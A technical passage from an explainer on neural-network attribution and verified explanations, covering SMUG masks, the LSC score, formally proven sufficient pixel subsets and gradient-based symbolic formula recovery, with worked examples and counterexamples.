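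Sahoo and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose a baseline image, a choice that affects ordinary IG. A neuron with zero activation is switched off, so zero is a more natural reference for a neuron than black is for a pixel. However, the mask reintroduces a reference value because it sets masked pixels to zero. In the notebook's settings for Inception-v1, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and zero is black. A patch that is already black adds nothing to any neuron's sum, whether or not the mask keeps it, so the smallest mask never includes it. The blackbird from the previous section would lose its black patches again. In the notebook's settings for a later network, Inception-v3, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the mask would leave out mid-grey patches instead.

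### Five constraints solved by hand

The paper's appendix prints the constraints for one ImageNet photograph with k = 5 and γ = 0. The fourth constraint involves six patches. With the patches renamed p₁ to p₆, it is

−20.87p₁ + 8.40p₂ − 122.72p₃ + 929.71p₄ + 85.52p₅ + 138.99p₆ − 0.01 > 0

Each coefficient is a patch's contribution to the neuron's sum, calculated by multiplying each pixel value in the patch by its weight and adding the results. Keeping only p₄ gives 929.70, and keeping only p₂ gives 8.39. Both are above zero, so the neuron stays active in either case. Both masks keep one patch, so they are equally good solutions. However, the neuron's sum on the full photograph is 1,019.02, of which p₄ preserves 91% and p₂ only 0.8%.

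The table extends this to all five constraints. It is a hand calculation from the printed numbers and not a result in the paper.

| Constraint | Constant term | Sum on the full image | Patches needed at γ = 0 | Patches that suffice alone at γ = 0 | Patches needed at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | 539.92 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.36 | 613.52 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.21 | 1,546.61 | 0 | none needed | 1 |
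| 4 | −0.01 | 1,019.02 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | +0.12 | 1,708.31 | 0 | none needed | 3 |

Constraints 3 and 5 have positive constant terms, so they hold even when the mask removes every patch. IG ranked the neurons for these constraints among the five most important in the layer, but at γ = 0 they have no influence on the mask. Constraint 3 also contains the largest coefficient in any constraint, 2,925.38, yet the smallest mask leaves out the corresponding patch.

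The other three constraints need one patch each, so the smallest mask has three patches. There are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 masks of that size, and some keep only patches that contribute very little. A reader shown one of these masks could not tell whether its patches were the neurons' main inputs or arbitrary choices among many.

Raising the threshold γ removes the ambiguity in this example. At γ = 0.5, three masks tie for the smallest, with six patches each. At γ = 0.9, the smallest mask is unique and has seven patches, including the patch with the largest coefficient from every constraint. Masks also grew as γ rose in the paper's own tests.

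The count of 120 assumes that the printed patch positions are correct, but those for the second constraint must contain errors. They lie up to 44 pixels apart, far more than a 7 × 7 pixel filter can cover, and many are not multiples of four, as the grid requires. If some of the second constraint's patches also belong to another constraint, a single patch could satisfy both and the count would change, though the ambiguity in the fourth constraint would remain.

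With 3,000 neurons, the constraints overlap much more. Each patch belongs to about six of them on average, so a patch that keeps several neurons active at once has an advantage, and ties may be less common than in the small example. The Google Research code still allows for ties, since it can exclude a mask that Z3 has found and request another. The notebook uses γ = 0 and takes the first mask that Z3 returns.

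Sahoo and colleagues tested values of k from 500 to 5,000 and γ at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. More neurons led to larger masks and longer solving times. Lowering γ made the masks smaller but slowed the solver, perhaps because a looser condition leaves more candidate masks to rule out.

### The ImageNet test

The main experiment used 3,304 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v1 had classified correctly. Sahoo and colleagues compared heatmaps from several methods using the LSC score, a measure that Dabkowski and Gal introduced in 2017. The score rewards a heatmap for pointing to a small rectangle that the network can still recognise:

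LSC = ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(c)

To compute the score, a program keeps the pixels whose heatmap value exceeds a threshold and draws the tightest rectangle around them. It crops the photograph to this rectangle and enlarges the crop to full size. The rectangle's share of the image area is a, and the network's confidence in the original class when given the enlarged crop is c. The program repeats this for about 100 thresholds and keeps the lowest score for each image, since lower is better.

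A rectangle around the whole image with a confidence of 1 scores 0. A crop with a quarter of the area and a confidence of 0.9 scores −1.39 + 0.11 = −1.28. Because of the floor of 0.05, no crop can score below −3.00. Above the floor, the score is the logarithm of a/c, so the last column below converts the average score into a typical crop size for a fully confident network.

| Method | Average LSC | Equivalent crop at full confidence |
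|---|---|---|
| SMUG | −1.26 | 28% of the image |
| SMUG without the solver | −1.23 | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | −1.10 | 33% |
| IG | −0.29 | 75% |

Grad-CAM, the third method in the table, also uses gradients. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the weighted maps to form a coarse heatmap. SMUG scored better than both Grad-CAM and IG, but the solver contributed little. The version without the solver achieves 0.94 of SMUG's 0.97-point gain over IG.

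Selecting neurons and spreading their scores over patches of pixels therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. One likely reason is that pixel-level IG has scattered noise, and a single stray pixel can stretch the rectangle across the photograph. SMUG uses only 3,000 first-layer neurons, and each takes its input from 49 pixel positions, so its score covers a small area. Both the selection and the spreading would tend to make the rectangle smaller.

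With the solver, SMUG's mask kept 17.7% of the image on average, compared with 43.3% without it. The paper describes this as a reduction of about 66%, but the two figures give 59%. Its text also quotes a score for IG that differs from the one in the results table. As Sahoo and colleagues point out, a smaller mask affects the LSC score only if the rectangle shrinks too. If the solver removes half the pixels inside a rectangle and leaves those at its edges, the score stays the same.

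Repeating the experiment with the released code will probably give somewhat different numbers. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the Inception-v1 in the code differs slightly from the one in the paper. They also advise against using newer versions of Z3 because they observed performance problems with them.

### How a rectangle can game the score

Sahoo and colleagues' own work provides evidence that the LSC score is a weak test of faithfulness. They wrote a program called OptBox that ignores how the network works and searches for the rectangle with the best score. It divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and tries all 2,025 rectangles that are at least two cells high and two cells wide. OptBox scored much better than SMUG, often by choosing a small, distinctive detail such as a typewriter's keyboard. SMUG's maps also covered other parts of the object, including the typewriter's tape.

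To show that such a rectangle can misrepresent the network, Sahoo and colleagues built an image with two copies of the same cat on a white background, one a quarter the size of the other. The network classified the image correctly with a confidence of 0.84. Removing the small cat lowered the confidence only to 0.83, while removing the large one lowered it to 0.15, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the large cat.

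OptBox nevertheless chose the small cat. Cropping and enlarging turns a small cat into a large one, so the network recognises the crop, and the smaller rectangle gets a better score. If two crops get the same confidence and one has a quarter of the other's area, the smaller one scores 1.39 points lower, provided both are above the floor. That is more than the difference between IG and SMUG on ImageNet.

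SMUG and IG both correctly gave most of their attribution to the large cat, which is what the image was designed to test. SMUG highlighted the cat's face, while IG highlighted its outline. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that IG may have done so because of the sharp contrast with the background. SMUG's focus on the face does not seem to come from the solver. A comment in the Google Research notebook describes the same difference between the methods on another cat photograph, where the version of SMUG without the solver also highlights the face.

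SMUG scored better than the boxes people drew around the objects, because many of the objects fill most of the photograph and so need large boxes. A good score suggests that the network can recognise a compact region after enlargement, but the network may not have used that region when it classified the full photograph.

### Words instead of pixels

For text, SMUG uses one mask value per word. Sahoo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict a beer reviewer's aroma rating from the written review. Reviews also discuss appearance, taste and price, so a good explanation should pick out the words about smell, which human annotators had marked.

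Sahoo and colleagues compared SMUG, SMUG without the solver, IG and SIS. They turned the output of SIS into a heatmap by giving each subset a relevance score between 0 and 1. They printed a few randomly chosen reviews with the words coloured by score and the annotated words underlined, and left readers to compare the methods by eye.

The paper gives no numerical result for the reviews. The LSC score does not carry over to text, because image networks train on randomly cropped and resized photographs and can therefore handle crops, whereas the review network had no comparable training on shortened texts. Agreement with the annotators would have been easier to measure, and the Google Research code includes functions that compare a heatmap with a ground truth. But high agreement would not have shown that an explanation was faithful. A network can predict the aroma rating from words about taste,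 and a correct explanation of that network would disagree with the annotators.

### Whether the kept pixels are sufficient

SMUG's constraints require the selected neurons to stay above a limit, but they don't include the network's output. IG scores link those neurons to the prediction. A mask can therefore satisfy every constraint and still change the prediction.

For example, in the small network at (2, 1) with k = 1, SMUG selects the first neuron, whose score was 6. Its constraint at γ = 0 is 2M₁ + M₂ − 1 > 0. Keeping only x₁ gives 2 − 1 = 1, which satisfies the constraint, while keeping only x₂ gives 0, which does not, so the smallest mask keeps only x₁. But the network's logit at (2, 0) is −1, so this mask flips the decision from positive to negative. The decision needs both inputs, as the table of four masks showed.

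The mask fails because x₂ both helped activate the first neuron and suppressed the second, whose activation lowers the logit. Removing x₂ reduces the first activation from 2 to 1, which the constraint permits, and raises the second from 3 to 4, which the constraint does not cover. SMUG selects only neurons with positive scores and sets only lower limits on their activations, so nothing prevents neurons that lower the logit from becoming more active.

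Raising γ to 0.9 helps in this case, because the constraint becomes 2M₁ + M₂ − 1 > 1.8 and only the mask that keeps both inputs satisfies it. But a high threshold doesn't guarantee that the mask preserves the decision. At the input (2.9, 0.2), keeping x₁ alone satisfies the constraint at γ = 0.9, because it preserves just over 90% of the first neuron's activation (1.9 out of 2.1). Yet removing x₂ lowers the logit from 0.7 to −0.1, which flips the decision.

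Two-neuron examples show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in Inception-v1. One could estimate this by giving the network the masked photographs and counting how many keep their label. The LSC score does not do this, because the crop contains every pixel inside the rectangle, including those that the mask removed. The result of such a test would also be hard to interpret, because a photograph with more than 80% of its pixels set to zero is as unfamiliar to the network as the masked digits were. Sahoo and colleagues designed SMUG to avoid relying on the network's response to such images, so they left that response out of the constraints. As a result, SMUG does not guarantee how the network will respond to a masked image.

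The method does not avoid unfamiliar inputs completely. To compute the IG scores, SMUG evaluates the deeper layers on first-layer activations scaled down towards zero, and real photographs might never produce some of those activations. The constraints do not have this problem, because a weighted sum behaves the same way on a masked photograph as on a whole one.

The same gap affects what a user can conclude about a network's faults. For several photographs that Inception-v1 had correctly labelled "parallel bars" or "horizontal bars", Sahoo and colleagues found that the heatmaps highlighted the gymnast more than the apparatus. They suggest that the network learned this bias from its training data, which is plausible because gymnasts probably appear in many training photographs of these classes. Confirming the bias would require removing the gymnast or the bars from the photograph and checking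 the label. SMUG's mask shows only that certain patches keep the selected first-layer neurons active. Proving that a set of pixels fixes the label requires constraints on every layer through to the output, as in the MNIST test.

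## Sufficient subsets that come with a proof

SMUG's constraints cover only the first layer, but other methods extend them to the output and prove that the chosen inputs determine the predicted class. The proof takes far more computation, and how useful it is depends on which changes to the remaining inputs it covers.

### What the proof covers

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define sufficiency for one network f, one input x and a radius ε. In the form they use for images, a set S of inputs is a sufficient explanation if

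f(x̃) has the same top class as f(x) for every x̃ with x̃ᵢ = xᵢ when i is in S and |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε otherwise

The abductive definition in the first section let the other inputs take any value. Limiting them to a radius around their original values makes the guarantee weaker but easier to prove. It also changes which subsets are sufficient, as the two-neuron network f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) shows. At the input (2, 1), its logit is 3, so the decision is positive.

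| Radius ε | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the empty set |
| 0.7 | x₁ alone or x₂ alone |
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ |

At ε = 1, for example, fixing x₂ at 1 leaves x₁ free to vary between 1 and 3. The logit is then x₁ + 1, which is at least 2. Fixing x₁ instead lets x₂ drop to 0, where the logit is −1.

Masking with zeros gave a different result for the same input, since only the mask that kept both inputs preserved the decision. A zero mask tests a single point, which may lie outside the radius, as x₁ = 0 does here for any ε below 2. Even if the class stays the same at zero, it may change at some value between zero and the original value.

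Sampling can miss points where the decision flips. At ε = 0.7 with both inputs free, the decision flips in one corner that makes up 1.6% of the allowed square. A hundred random samples would miss that corner about one time in five. Anchors, which searches for nearly sufficient subsets by sampling, can make this error, and an image has hundreds of inputs instead of two.

### Two meanings of "minimal"

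The full set of inputs is always sufficient, so a useful explanation must also be small. A subset-minimal explanation stops being sufficient if any member is dropped, while a cardinally minimal one has the fewest members of any sufficient set. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂x₃ with inputs between 0 and 1, and its decision is positive when the result exceeds 0.5. At (1, 1, 1), the set {x₂, x₃} is subset-minimal, because it is sufficient and neither member is sufficient alone. It is not cardinally minimal, because {x₁} is also sufficient.

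For general networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). The search is for a set that keeps the class the same under every allowed change, so even checking one proposed set can be hard. Most methods therefore compute subset-minimal explanations instead.

Neural additive models are an exception because they pass each input through its own small network and add the results, so inputs do not interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of minimal explanation on a model of this type. When the model has a single output score, the most that freeing one input can lower the score does not depend on the other inputs. A program can therefore free the inputs that can lower the score least, stopping before their combined effect reaches the margin. The inputs that remain fixed form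 the smallest possible sufficient subset.

### Freeing one input at a time

The basic algorithm starts with every input fixed and goes through them in some order. For each input, it calls a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the class cannot change when that input and those already freed vary. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm frees the input. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the input stays in the explanation.

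The program needs only one pass over the inputs. Freeing more inputs later only enlarges the set of allowed changes, so an input that had to stay fixed must still stay fixed. An image with 784 pixels therefore needs 784 verifier calls, unless the program tests inputs in batches.

The order in which the algorithm tries to free inputs cannot make the result insufficient, but it can make it larger. With x₁ + x₂x₃, an algorithm that begins with x₁ frees it and then has to keep x₂ and x₃. One that begins with x₂ or x₃ frees both and keeps only x₁. Ideally, the algorithm would free unimportant inputs first, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the explanation is supposed to reveal which inputs are important.

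Published systems avoid this by using an estimate that takes little compute, usually one derived from the verifier's own bounds. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a system that ranks inputs using a sensitivity map computed by propagating bounds through the network. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) vary one input at a time and compute a lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Inputs that leave the largest gap come first in the ranking.

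Neither order uses gradients or IG. Bassan and colleagues tested three orders on MNIST but did not test IG. Subsets averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 with Shapley values, and 231 with the plain pixel order. The gap between sensitivity and Shapley values is hard to interpret because subset sizes varied widely between images, and the paper describes the sensitivity order as lowest first in one place and descending in another.

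IG would be easy to try because a bad ranking could not invalidate the proof. In the example x₁ + x₂x₃, IG from a zero baseline gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), and freeing the inputs with the lowest scores first finds the smallest set. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1), so it does not rank the inputs. This is only one hand-made function, so it is little evidence about image networks.

### Why verification is hard

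A verifier is slowed by having to consider each ReLU both on and off, as Z3 was on the MNIST digits, but it only needs to do this for ReLUs whose sum can change sign within the radius. Bassan and colleagues cite proofs that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is an easy way to check it, but no known algorithm can quickly find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network.

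Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so in practice the verifier stops at a time limit.

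An incomplete verifier skips some or all of this splitting. Its proofs are still valid, but it may fail to prove a true claim. The simplest kind tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. In the two-neuron network at ε = 1 with x₂ fixed, the first neuron ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 5. Combining the worst values gives a lower bound of 3 × 1 − 5 = −2, although the true minimum is 2. The bound is loose because it pairs x₁ = 1 in the first neuron with x₁ = 3 in the second. With this bound, the basic algorithm would keep x₁ as well as x₂, so the explanation would still be sufficient but no longer minimal.

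Better bounds express the output as a linear function of the inputs, which lets them account for such dependencies. They would give the exact minimum here because both neurons stay active. On deep networks, they become loose too.

### Proving it on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed by running the verifier on a smaller, abstract network. For the changes being tested, their method computes the range of each neuron's output and looks for neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid neurons that all stay close to 1. It removes these neurons and adds their possible contribution to the next layer's constant term, which becomes an interval. The abstract network therefore outputs a range for each class.

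The original network's output always lies within those ranges because each layer of the abstract network allows every value the original layer could produce. If the lowest score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, no allowed change can put another class ahead in the original network. A subset that is shown to be sufficient for the abstract network in this way is therefore also sufficient for the original.

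A subset that is minimal for the abstract network may not be minimal for the original, because the ranges also include outputs the original never produces. Take the two-neuron network again with ε = 0.5 and replace the second neuron with its range. Fixing x₁ gives a lower bound of 1 on the logit, and fixing x₂ gives 0.5, so either input alone is sufficient. With both free, the second neuron's range is 1.5 to 4.5 and the lower bound is 3 × 1 − 4.5 = −1.5, so one input must be fixed in the abstract network, even though none has to be in the original, where the logit never falls below 0.5.

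Refinement closes this gap. When a proof fails, the method runs the original network on a counterexample from the abstract one. If the original's class also changes, the input must stay fixed. Otherwise, the failure may come from the abstraction, so the method restores some neurons and tries again. In the small example, the abstract network fails at (1.5, 0.5), but the original's logit there is 0.5. Restoring the second neuron completes the proof.

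The experiments began with 10% of the neurons and restored another 10% at each step. In the worst case, this restores the original network, so the final subset is the one the basic algorithm would find if it checked the inputs in the same order. This assumes the verifier can settle every query on the original network. If a query times out, the subset may include an unnecessary input.

### Subset sizes, running times and heuristics

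The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The MNIST network had layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and the other two were small convolutional networks. The table gives average subset sizes at time limits of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 seconds for GTSRB.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
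| Radius ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Subset size, basic algorithm | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Subset size, abstraction and refinement | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Running time, basic algorithm | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Running time, abstraction and refinement | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Anchors subsets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS subsets that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The new method cut running time by 36% to 56%, but explaining one traffic sign image still took almost three hours. An appendix gives the new method's subset size on GTSRB as 101.7 instead of 230.6. This is probably a copying error, since 101.7 is also the standard deviation of the basic algorithm's result.

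Anchors took about a second or less per image, and most of its subsets failed the test. SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, longer than computing the proof took. The test is stricter than SIS's own goal, which is only to preserve the network's confidence when the removed pixels take a fixed masking value. Still, a user would usually be wrong to read SIS's subsets as guarantees against small changes.

On GTSRB, 93% of the pixels in the verified subsets lay inside the annotated sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. However, checking pixels against annotation boxes is as weak a test here as it was for IG.

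### Larger networks

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately cannot justify this, because two inputs may each leave the class unchanged when varied alone but change it when varied together, as x₁ and x₂ do in x₁ + x₂x₃. For each rival class, FAME computes a linear upper bound on that class's lead over the predicted class. Each free pixel adds its worst-case contribution, which is the bound's slope for that pixel multiplied by the allowed change. If the total is at or below zero for every rival, all those pixels can vary together without changing the class.

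An IG attribution also multiplies a slope by a change in the input. IG averages the slope along one line, whereas FAME's bound holds for every input in the region.

On four small networks, FAME followed by VeriX+ was faster than VeriX+ alone. Its subsets were smaller on three of the networks but larger on the fourth (333 inputs against 313), despite the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations. FAME also handled ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. On this network, the full procedure freed an average of 241 of 1,024 pixels, so the explanation covered 76% of the image. An earlier stage reportedly freed an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes. The last stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images.

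De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used a larger network, with about 230,000 ReLUs, but tested only three images per dataset. Their program, FaVeX, reuses the verifier's earlier case splits, since successive queries differ by only one or a few free inputs. Even so, the ordinary procedure took about four hours per MNIST digit and kept 452 of 784 pixels, all because the verifier timed out rather than because it found a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also treats the search for a minimal subset as a family of related queries.

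FaVeX can instead label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. This took 74 minutes and produced about the same total, 457 pixels. For 207 of them, the verifier found a change that altered the class, so these form a more informative core. But each of the 207 changes the class in combination with the unknown pixels, so it might have been unnecessary if those had stayed fixed.

The results for language concern much smaller systems. Bassan and colleagues explained a classifier of medical sentences in 0.66 seconds, but they allowed changes only to a numerical embedding of the sentence, not to its words. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies solvers to small circuits extracted from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

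### Proofs over unrealistic inputs

A pixel stays in the explanation if any allowed combination of values for the free pixels changes the class, even one that no camera would produce. With a large radius, such combinations are common, and the subset can grow until it is barely informative. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban criticize their own ordinary explanations for MNIST on these grounds, having let each free pixel vary by a quarter of the range from black to white. Bassan and colleagues found that even raising the MNIST radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average subset from 59 pixels to 219.

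Shrinking the radius makes the subset smaller but the proof less relevant. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is smaller than that, so the proof covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

A proof over a small radius also differs from IG because it identifies pixels whose slight changes might flip the class, and these are not necessarily the pixels that led the network to recognise the object. The more robust the prediction, the fewer pixels the proof has to hold fixed. For example, at ε = 0.5 the two-neuron network's smallest sufficient set is empty, even though setting either input to zero removes the positive decision.

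## When two functions express the same concept: recovering a formula from gradient directions

A sufficient subset identifies inputs that fix a decision, but not the calculation that combines them. A network that needs both x₁ and x₂ might multiply them or combine them in another way, and a formula would show which. Wetzel searches for a formula by comparing gradient directions, because functions built on the same formula have gradients that lie along the same line. The chain rule supports this idea, but the equivalence Wetzel claims to prove is false as stated and needs further conditions.

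### A readable formula inside a distortion

Suppose a network learns to decide whether x₁x₂ exceeds 1. Its logit must be positive on one side of the curve x₁x₂ = 1 and negative on the other, but the labels do not determine how quickly it rises. It could be x₁x₂ − 1, or it could be

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂)³ + x₁x₂ − 2

which is positive for exactly the same inputs. Wetzel writes the general case as

F(x) = σ(φ(g(x)))

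Here σ is the sigmoid, g is a readable formula that Wetzel calls the concept, and φ is a one-to-one function of a single variable that distorts g. In the example, g is x₁x₂ and φ(t) is t³ + t − 2. In a trained network, φ results from thousands of weights and may have no short formula.

Symbolic regression on the values of f has to reproduce φ as well as g. Even in this small example, the formula for f is several times as long as x₁x₂. With a more complicated φ, the search could use all its allowed nodes to fit φ. Fitting a formula to the class labels would avoid φ, but that formula might separate the classes differently from the network.

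Gradients offer a way around the distortion. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

At any one point, φ′(g(x)) is a single number that multiplies every component of ∇g, so it can stretch, shrink or reverse the gradient but always leaves it on the same line. At (2, 1), the gradient of x₁x₂ is (1, 2). The derivative of φ at t = 2 is 3 × 2² + 1 = 13, so the gradient of f is (13, 26). Dividing either gradient by its length gives (0.447, 0.894). A program can therefore check whether x₁x₂ matches the network by comparing gradient directions, without knowing φ.

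### Two definitions of "the same concept"

For Wetzel, two functions express the same concept if each can be reconstructed from the other. This gives a class of functions for every formula g:

H̃(g) = all f such that f = φ(g) for some one-to-one, continuously differentiable φ

Testing membership directly would require finding φ, so Wetzel defines a second class by gradient directions:

H(g) = all f such that, at every point of D, ∇f/‖∇f‖ = ∇g/‖∇g‖ or both gradients are zero

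D is the region that contains the data, and ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. Wetzel claims that the two classes are equal if f and g are continuously differentiable and D is compact and simply connected. In two dimensions, the condition on D roughly means that it is bounded, includes its edges, and is in one piece without holes.

The claim has two parts, and each has counterexamples. The first is that every one-to-one distortion of g keeps the gradient direction, so H̃(g) lies inside H(g). The second is that every function with the same gradient directions as g is such a distortion, so H(g) lies inside H̃(g). *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2025) uses the same definitions and applies the method to neurons in hidden layers. When introducing the classes, Wetzel derives the first part from the chain rule, whereas Patel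 and Wetzel state the second.

### Distortions that change the direction

A decreasing φ reverses the gradient. For example, −g is a one-to-one distortion of g, with φ(t) = −t, but its unit gradient is the negative of g's, so it belongs to H̃(g) and not to H(g). The definition of H(g) requires the two gradients to be equal after normalisation, while Wetzel shows only that they are parallel, which includes pointing in opposite directions.

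The reversal causes little trouble in a classifier. If the positive class is the one with large g, a one-to-one φ must be increasing, and the directions agree. A hidden neuron has no labels to determine its sign. Two of the formulas that Patel and Wetzel recovered from hidden neurons were the negative of a matrix determinant and a matrix trace divided by −0.878, which suggests that those neurons computed decreasing functions of the determinant and the trace. The search can add the minus sign to the formula, though this sometimes requires extra nodes.

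The second problem is that φ′ can be zero at a point even when φ is invertible. Wetzel argues that invertibility rules this out, but it only makes φ itself strictly increasing or decreasing. For example, φ(t) = t³ is invertible, yet its derivative is zero at t = 0. With g = x₁ and f = x₁³, the gradient of g at x₁ = 0 is (1, 0) and the gradient of f is (0, 0). The zero gradient has no direction, so f is outside H(g).

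The same example shows that H̃(g) is not an equivalence class, although Wetzel calls it one. The function x₁³ belongs to H̃(x₁), but x₁ does not belong to H̃(x₁³), because the cube root that turns x₁³ back into x₁ has no derivative at 0. Requiring φ′ to be positive everywhere removes both problems but also excludes decreasing distortions.

Few data points will fall exactly where φ′ is zero. Points nearby matter more, because the network's gradient is very short there and small errors can greatly change its direction. An error of length 0.1 can turn a gradient of length 2 by at most 3 degrees, but one of length 0.2 by up to 30 degrees. Normalisation then gives both points equal weight. Patel and Wetzel add a small constant to the length before dividing, which prevents division by zero and shortens the vectors from the flattest points.

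### Equal directions without a shared formula

The other half of the claim fails for a different reason. The following counterexample does not come from the papers cited here. Let D be the square with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, let g = x₁², and let

f = x₁² where x₁ ≥ 0, and f = 2x₁² where x₁ < 0

Both functions are continuously differentiable, since the two pieces of f meet at x₁ = 0 with value 0 and slope 0. Both unit gradients are (1, 0) on the right half of the square and (−1, 0) on the left half, and both gradients are zero on the line between them, so f belongs to H(g). But g is 0.25 at both x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = −0.5, while f is 0.25 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so f cannot be written as φ(g) for any function φ.

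The square satisfies all of Wetzel's conditions, so the error must be in the proof. The proof defines φ′ by the equation ∇f = φ′(g)∇g and then integrates φ′ to obtain φ. This assumes the ratio of the two gradient lengths depends only on the value of g. In the counterexample, the ratio is 1 at x₁ = 0.5 and 2 at x₁ = −0.5, so φ′(0.25) would have to equal both 1 and 2.

A formula recovered from such a network can misclassify inputs even when its gradient directions match the network's perfectly. Suppose the network's decision is positive when f exceeds 0.5, which happens for x₁ above 0.707 and for x₁ below −0.5. The search returns x₁², whose gradient directions agree with those of f everywhere. But the rule "x₁² exceeds a threshold" assigns x₁ and −x₁ the same class, so even the best threshold is wrong on about 10% of the square, and comparing gradient directions cannot detect this error.

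The converse fails here because the set where g = 0.25 consists of two separate lines, x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = −0.5. A set on which a function has one fixed value is called a level set. Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information*, prove that the converse holds when every level set of g is smoothly path-connected, meaning that a smooth path inside the set joins any two of its points. They developed the result to build fast approximations of slow simulations. They also give a general way to construct counterexamples, by making f constant on each separate part of a level set but with a different value on each part.

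The proof takes two points x and y with g(x) = g(y) and a path between them along which g stays constant. Because g does not change along the path, the path is perpendicular to ∇g at every point. Since ∇f lies along the same line as ∇g, the path is also perpendicular to ∇f, so f stays constant too and f(x) = f(y). We can then define φ(c) as the value of f at any point where g = c, which gives f = φ(g).

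The result leads to a corrected equivalence, although it does not by itself make φ one-to-one. Suppose D is open and connected, ∇g is non-zero throughout D, and every level set of g is smoothly path-connected. Then f has the same unit gradient as g everywhere in D exactly when f = φ(g) for some φ with a positive derivative. If f = φ(g) for such a φ, the unit gradients are equal by the chain rule. Conversely, if the unit gradients are equal, Bigoni and colleagues' result supplies φ, and the derivative of φ is ‖∇f‖/‖∇g‖, which is positive.

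When the level sets are not connected, a weaker result still holds. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a general version in which matching gradients make one function depend on others near each point, though the rule may differ from place to place. In the counterexample, f equals g near any point on the right and 2g near any point on the left.

Whether a level set is connected depends on the shape of the data region as well as on the formula. The level sets of x₁² + 2x₂² are ellipses, which are connected in the whole plane. But on the square from −1 to 1, the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² = 1.5 extends past the left and right sides, so the square contains two separate arcs, one at the top and one at the bottom. The curve x₁x₂ = 1 has two branches if the data include negative inputs, and one if both inputs are always positive.

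The condition is easy to check in some cases. A linear g satisfies it on any convex region, because the line segment between two points of a level set stays in the set. It also holds on a box if g strictly rises or strictly falls with each input throughout the box, as x₁x₂ does for positive inputs. *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (Filom, Kording and Farhoodi, 2020) similarly extends a local result to a whole box by requiring certain partial derivatives never to be zero. For polynomials in general, counting the separate parts of a level set is a hard problem in algebraic geometry. Bigoni and colleagues use polynomials without checking the condition and report that they work well numerically.

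### The search for matching directions

Wetzel turns the definition of H(g) into an algorithm for a trained classifier:

1. Remove the final sigmoid, which leaves the logit f.
2. Choose the data points at which to compute gradients, and discard those where the network is almost certain.
3. Compute ∇f with respect to the inputs at each remaining point and divide it by its length.
4. Search expression trees for a formula T whose normalised gradients are as close as possible to these.

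The first step avoids rounding errors where the sigmoid's slope is close to zero. In theory it does not affect the gradient directions, because that slope is always positive.

The second step keeps only points where the network's probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which corresponds to logits between about −9.2 and 9.2. Outside that range, training does little to correct any odd bends in f. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the training signal at the logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is only −0.0001 for a correct prediction of 0.9999. Because of this selection, the search never compares the formula with the network where the network is most confident.

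Points do not need labels at this stage. When data are scarce, Wetzel suggests adding unlabelled data or slightly altered copies of the training points, though the published experiments did not do this. For a hidden neuron, Patel and Wetzel differentiate the neuron's value instead of the logit, and the rest of the search is the same.

The search uses the library behind PySR, which normally fits a formula to one target number per data point. Wetzel modified it to accept a gradient at each point, differentiate every candidate formula, and compare the two gradients after normalising them. Candidates could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and exponential, and have at most 30 nodes. As in ordinary symbolic regression, the output is a Pareto front of formulas.

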